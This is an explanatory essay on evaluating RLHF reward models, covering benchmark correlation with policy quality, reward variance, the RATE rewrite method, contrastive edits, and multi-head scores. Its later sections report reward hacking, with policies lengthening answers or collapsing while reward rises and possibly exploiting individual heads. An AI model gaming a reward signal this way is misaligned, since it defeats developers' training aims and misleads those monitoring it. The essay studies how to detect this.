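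A filter that applies one threshold to all prompts could therefore remove whole topics instead of bad answers. It is safer to keep the best of several responses to each prompt, or to subtract the prompt's average score before applying the threshold. Reinforcement learning already makes a similar adjustment. In the setting that Shang and colleagues analyse, a response becomes more likely only if its score exceeds the policy's current average for the prompt, so $h(x)$ has no effect.

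### Does a better benchmark score lead to a better policy?

The overall score is mostly enough to predict how well a reward model will perform in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues used a language model to generate 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests, covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they selected. This is unsurprising, since the benchmark and best-of-N sampling both require the reward model to find the best response in a fixed set.

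Training a policy is different, because the policy keeps producing new responses and shifts towards those the reward model scores highly. Malik and colleagues also trained a language model with 17 reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Training it directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, raised this to 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about the same level, provided they suited the policy. A low benchmark score predicted poor results, but a higher score within that range made little difference.

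Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different kinds of prompts, even if the reward model ranked near the top of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the published model directly.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, the original RewardBench score correlates negatively with the quality of the trained policy.

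Razin and colleagues offer one explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. For a policy's responses to one prompt, the reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn responses. If $V$ is the average variance over the training prompts at the start, the time needed to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as

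$$V^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound. A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train the policy slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They also made a version of ArmoRM whose scores were closer together but in the same order. The table shows some of these models after all scores were put on a common scale. ArmoRM is 100% accurate by definition, because its scores were used as the ground truth.

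| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, scores pushed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the altered ArmoRM produced gains much more slowly than training on less accurate models. In roughly the first two passes through the data, using one of the trained reward models even raised ArmoRM's score faster than using ArmoRM itself. The advantage was temporary, because gains from the inaccurate models levelled off sooner with longer training and could reverse.

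Across the reward models, improvement after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlation is based on only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be both accurate and slow, so it does not mean that accuracy is harmful. The average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

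Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy measure. If a reward model ranks a bad response above a good one but scores the bad response below the policy's average, training will usually not make the bad response more likely, so they stopped counting such cases as errors. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, the new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

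*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with policy quality than other benchmarks' scores do, for both best-of-N sampling and PPO. This is the paper's own comparison, and it concerns personalised responses.

A good benchmark score is thus strong evidence that a reward model will work well for best-of-N sampling, but only a first screening for training. This weakens the case for relying on benchmarks more than the case for relying on the overall score, because a developer can calculate reward variance from overall scores alone by sampling a few responses per prompt from the policy.

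### Measuring what a model rewards: RATE

The overall score can also reveal what a reward model favours, if someone varies the responses and records how the score changes. A simple approach is to compare the average score of long responses with that of short ones. But long responses may also be more accurate or better written, so the difference could come from those qualities.

Reber and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of one attribute with everything else held constant. If $Y(1)$ is a response with the attribute and $Y(0)$ is the same response without it, the average effect is

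$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\big].$$

Nobody has both versions of a response, so they had GPT-4o write the missing one. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), has five steps:

1. Choose an attribute with two values, such as long and short, and label each response.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite each response to the opposite value and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to rewrite the result back to the original value.
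4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
5. Average these differences over all responses.

Reber and colleagues compare two rewrites of a response, rather than the original and one rewrite, because rewriting has side effects. GPT-4o corrects typing errors even when the instructions forbid other changes. In one test, they scored film reviews with the Bradley-Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone, and measured the effect of starting with a vowel, which should be zero. One review full of typing errors began with a vowel and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the errors, which raised the score to −5.6. The second rewrite began with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly put the effect of an initial vowel at −2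 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct value of zero.

Reber and colleagues then added more and more typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel. The estimates from simple averages and from a single rewrite moved further from zero, but RATE's stayed close to it. They ran a similar test on ArmoRM with 5,148 HelpSteer responses, selected so that helpful responses were increasingly likely to be complex. The estimate of helpfulness's effect from simple averages rose with this correlation, although ArmoRM had not changed, while RATE's estimate remained nearly constant.

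The eight ELI5 answers let readers follow the calculation for length in ArmoRM. Four of the originals were long and four were short.

| Method | What it compares | Estimated effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averages | long originals with short originals | 0.0141 |
| One rewrite | each original with its first rewrite | 0.0188 |
| RATE | each first rewrite with its second rewrite | 0.0020 |

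Lengthening the four short answers raised their scores by 0.029 on average, but shortening them again lowered the scores by only 0.004. So most of the increase probably came from other changes that GPT-4o made, such as tidier writing. The RATE estimate has a standard error of about 0.0026, so it is compatible with no effect. Eight answers are far too few for a conclusion about ArmoRM, but they show how much the second rewrite can change the estimate.

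In the full study, which covered ArmoRM and other leading reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long responses may be mainly a product of simple averaging. They also tested OffsetBias, a model that the company NCSOFT designed to reduce length and other biases. Measured with RATE, OffsetBias improved on length less than it first appeared to, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

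ArmoRM's verbosity correction is open to the same objection as simple averages, because the model's developers set the penalties from correlations in UltraFeedback. If verbose responses in UltraFeedback also tend to be better, the penalties remove some credit that those responses deserved. Running RATE on ArmoRM with and without the correction would show how large the problem is.

### Where RATE can go wrong

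Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the correct average if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score separately from the attribute itself. The first assumption can fail badly. To make an answer about a criminal justice degree negative, GPT-4o changed what graduates are "able to" do to what they are "unable to" do. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 after the second rewrite. The second rewrite can't cancel this side effect because the answer becomes false whenever it becomes negative, so the estimated effect of sentiment includes the effect of accuracy.

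Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites and improving the instructions until the changes look right, which is a subjective check. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice costs only about $60. According to the ICML 2025 conference summary of *RATE*, if training fails to make a language model more helpful or concise, a developer can use the method to check whether the reward model caused the failure.

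### Finding the edit that reverses a preference

RATE produces an average over many responses. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start from a single comparison instead. They look for small edits that would make the reward model change its mind about which response is better. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness, clarity and relevance, GPT-4o identifies the relevant words in both responses.
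2. Focusing on those words, it makes the winning response worse on that attribute. It separately makes the losing response better.
3. The reward model scores each edited response, and the tester compares it with the other original response.
4. If the preference reverses, the edit is a counterfactual. If it doesn't, the edit is a semifactual, an example of a change that made no difference to the outcome.

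Jiang and colleagues applied this to three small reward models and three datasets, explaining 150 comparisons for each reward model and dataset. Their edits could reverse a comparison from both sides, once by worsening the winner and once by improving the loser, for 80% of comparisons about helpfulness, 69% of those about harmlessness and 33% of those from HelpSteer2. Two other ways of editing never did better than 26%.

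How often edits to an attribute reverse a model's preference between two responses indicates how sensitive the model is to that attribute. Only one of the three models had trained on the harmlessness data. On that data, its preferences reversed more distinctively than the others' when an edit made the winning response more harmful. Jiang and colleagues knew about this difference in training beforehand, so the result supports their method.

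The edits can also reveal differences between models that prefer the same reply. In one example, two models preferred a reply that withheld information about the owner of a phone number. The first stopped preferring it when it became ruder, less relevant or less assertive. The second stopped only when it revealed sensitive information or became less informative. Both models would be correct on a benchmark, although only the second seems to have responded mainly to privacy. This example was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

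GPT-4o had often made a reply such as "What do you mean?" less polite by inserting "the hell", and some reward models gave the rude version a higher score, so Jiang and colleagues collected 110 such pairs for a larger test. The three small models preferred the rude version in 51% to 75% of the pairs, OffsetBias in 30%, and a Skywork model in 15%. The Skywork model was then the best on RewardBench among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but its overall scores on these pairs revealed a fault that its benchmark result had not.

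Reversal rates need to be interpreted as carefully as removal tests on heads. Almost any edit can reverse a very close comparison, so a model that gives many close scores will look sensitive to everything. The edits can also have side effects, which Jiang and colleagues do not cancel with a second rewrite.

Both methods work on any reward model that returns a score, including one that a company offers only as an online service, because they don't need named heads or coefficients. But the tester has to choose which attributes to test, so both methods can miss a preference that nobody thought to look for.

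### Equal scores for different responses

Suppose a reward model has two heads, for helpfulness and safety, each with a coefficient of 0.5. One response gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Another gets 0.6 for both. The overall scores are

$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3=0.6,\qquad 0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.6=0.6 .$$

A developer of a medical chatbot might want to accept the second response and reject the first. A threshold on the overall score can't separate them, because it would accept or reject both. A rule that rejects any response with a safety score below 0.5 can, but it requires the head scores. The coefficients don't help, because they are the same for both responses.

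The average overall score can also hide a decline in one objective during training. If a policy's average safety score falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while its average score on the other, equally weighted objective rises from 0.6 to 0.9, its overall score rises from 0.60 to 0.65.

### What a rising score leaves open

In an experiment by Shang and colleagues, the total reward would have been misleading without its parts. They added the same two instructions to every prompt in a training set, such as an instruction to start the response with a verb. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, received a reward of 0.5 for each instruction it followed. An average reward of 0.5 could mean that the model always followed the first instruction and never the second, or that it followed each half the time.

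They plotted the two instructions separately. When the model was much more likely to follow one at the start, it could end up learning only that one. Giving a reward of 1 for following both and 0 otherwise could lead it to learn both. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, either reward usually worked.

Their theory explains why training can stall on a partial success. In the simplest case, the model's raw output for a response $y$ changes at the rate

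$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y)-V\big],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the current average reward. Take rewards of 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for everything else, as in one of their simulations. If the best response starts with a probability of 1% and the mediocre one with 20%, the average reward is −0.62. The upward push is then 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best response and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The mediocre response gains probability much faster because the policy already produces it more often.

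Partial rewards can still work when one instruction is much easier than the other at the start. Shang and colleagues also found cases like this in which the model learned both instructions quickly with partial rewards, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

Length can also rise unnoticed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer responses when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. A reader could not have told from the score curve alone whether answers were getting better or only longer. The paper also found that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not reliably produce a better policy, and that its vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more.

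*R-Align* (2026) describes a more serious failure. It compares two language models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that act as reward models by writing judgments of responses. They performed similarly on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in training with either one. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests of general knowledge, science, coding and instruction following, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

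These experiments used rule-based checks, response lengths and separate tests, not learned heads. They are good evidence that a developer needs a second measurement in addition to the overall score, but weaker evidence that it should come from the heads. For length, a word count is more reliable than a verbosity head.

Head scores are convenient to monitor because ArmoRM already calculates all 19 for every response. They could give an early sign that safety is falling while helpfulness rises. But a policy that learns to exploit the overall score may also exploit individual heads, so a rising helpfulness score doesn't prove that responses are more helpful. A head that doesn't count towards the reward is a somewhat more independent monitor. For example, NVIDIA's recommended training weights for its 70B reward model leave out complexity and verbosity, so a developer could watch those two heads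 during training. But they share a backbone with the other three heads, so the same flaw could affect all five.

### Two claims about what lies beneath the score

The synonym example supports the claim that a coefficient can be uninformative about what matters for a prompt, but it gives no reason to ignore the head scores. Training the gate leaves ArmoRM's frozen heads unchanged, so even an arbitrary split of weight between two heads affects neither head's score. A head can still fail to measure the quality it is named after, but that is a different problem and is tested separately.

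Head scores can show that a response is dangerous, but it doesn't follow that the coefficient on safety measures how much safety matters for the prompt.

A tester learns more from RATE by also recording the head scores and calculating the contribution differences between the two rewrites. Suppose that lengthening a response raises its helpfulness score by 0.05 and its verbosity score by 0.30, and leaves the other heads unchanged. With coefficients of 0.6 and −0.1, the two contribution differences are 0.03 and −0.03, so the overall score does not change. A tester with only the overall score would conclude that the model ignores length on this prompt. The contribution differences show that length has two opposite effects that cancel. On a prompt with different coefficients, the same edit could raise or lower the score.
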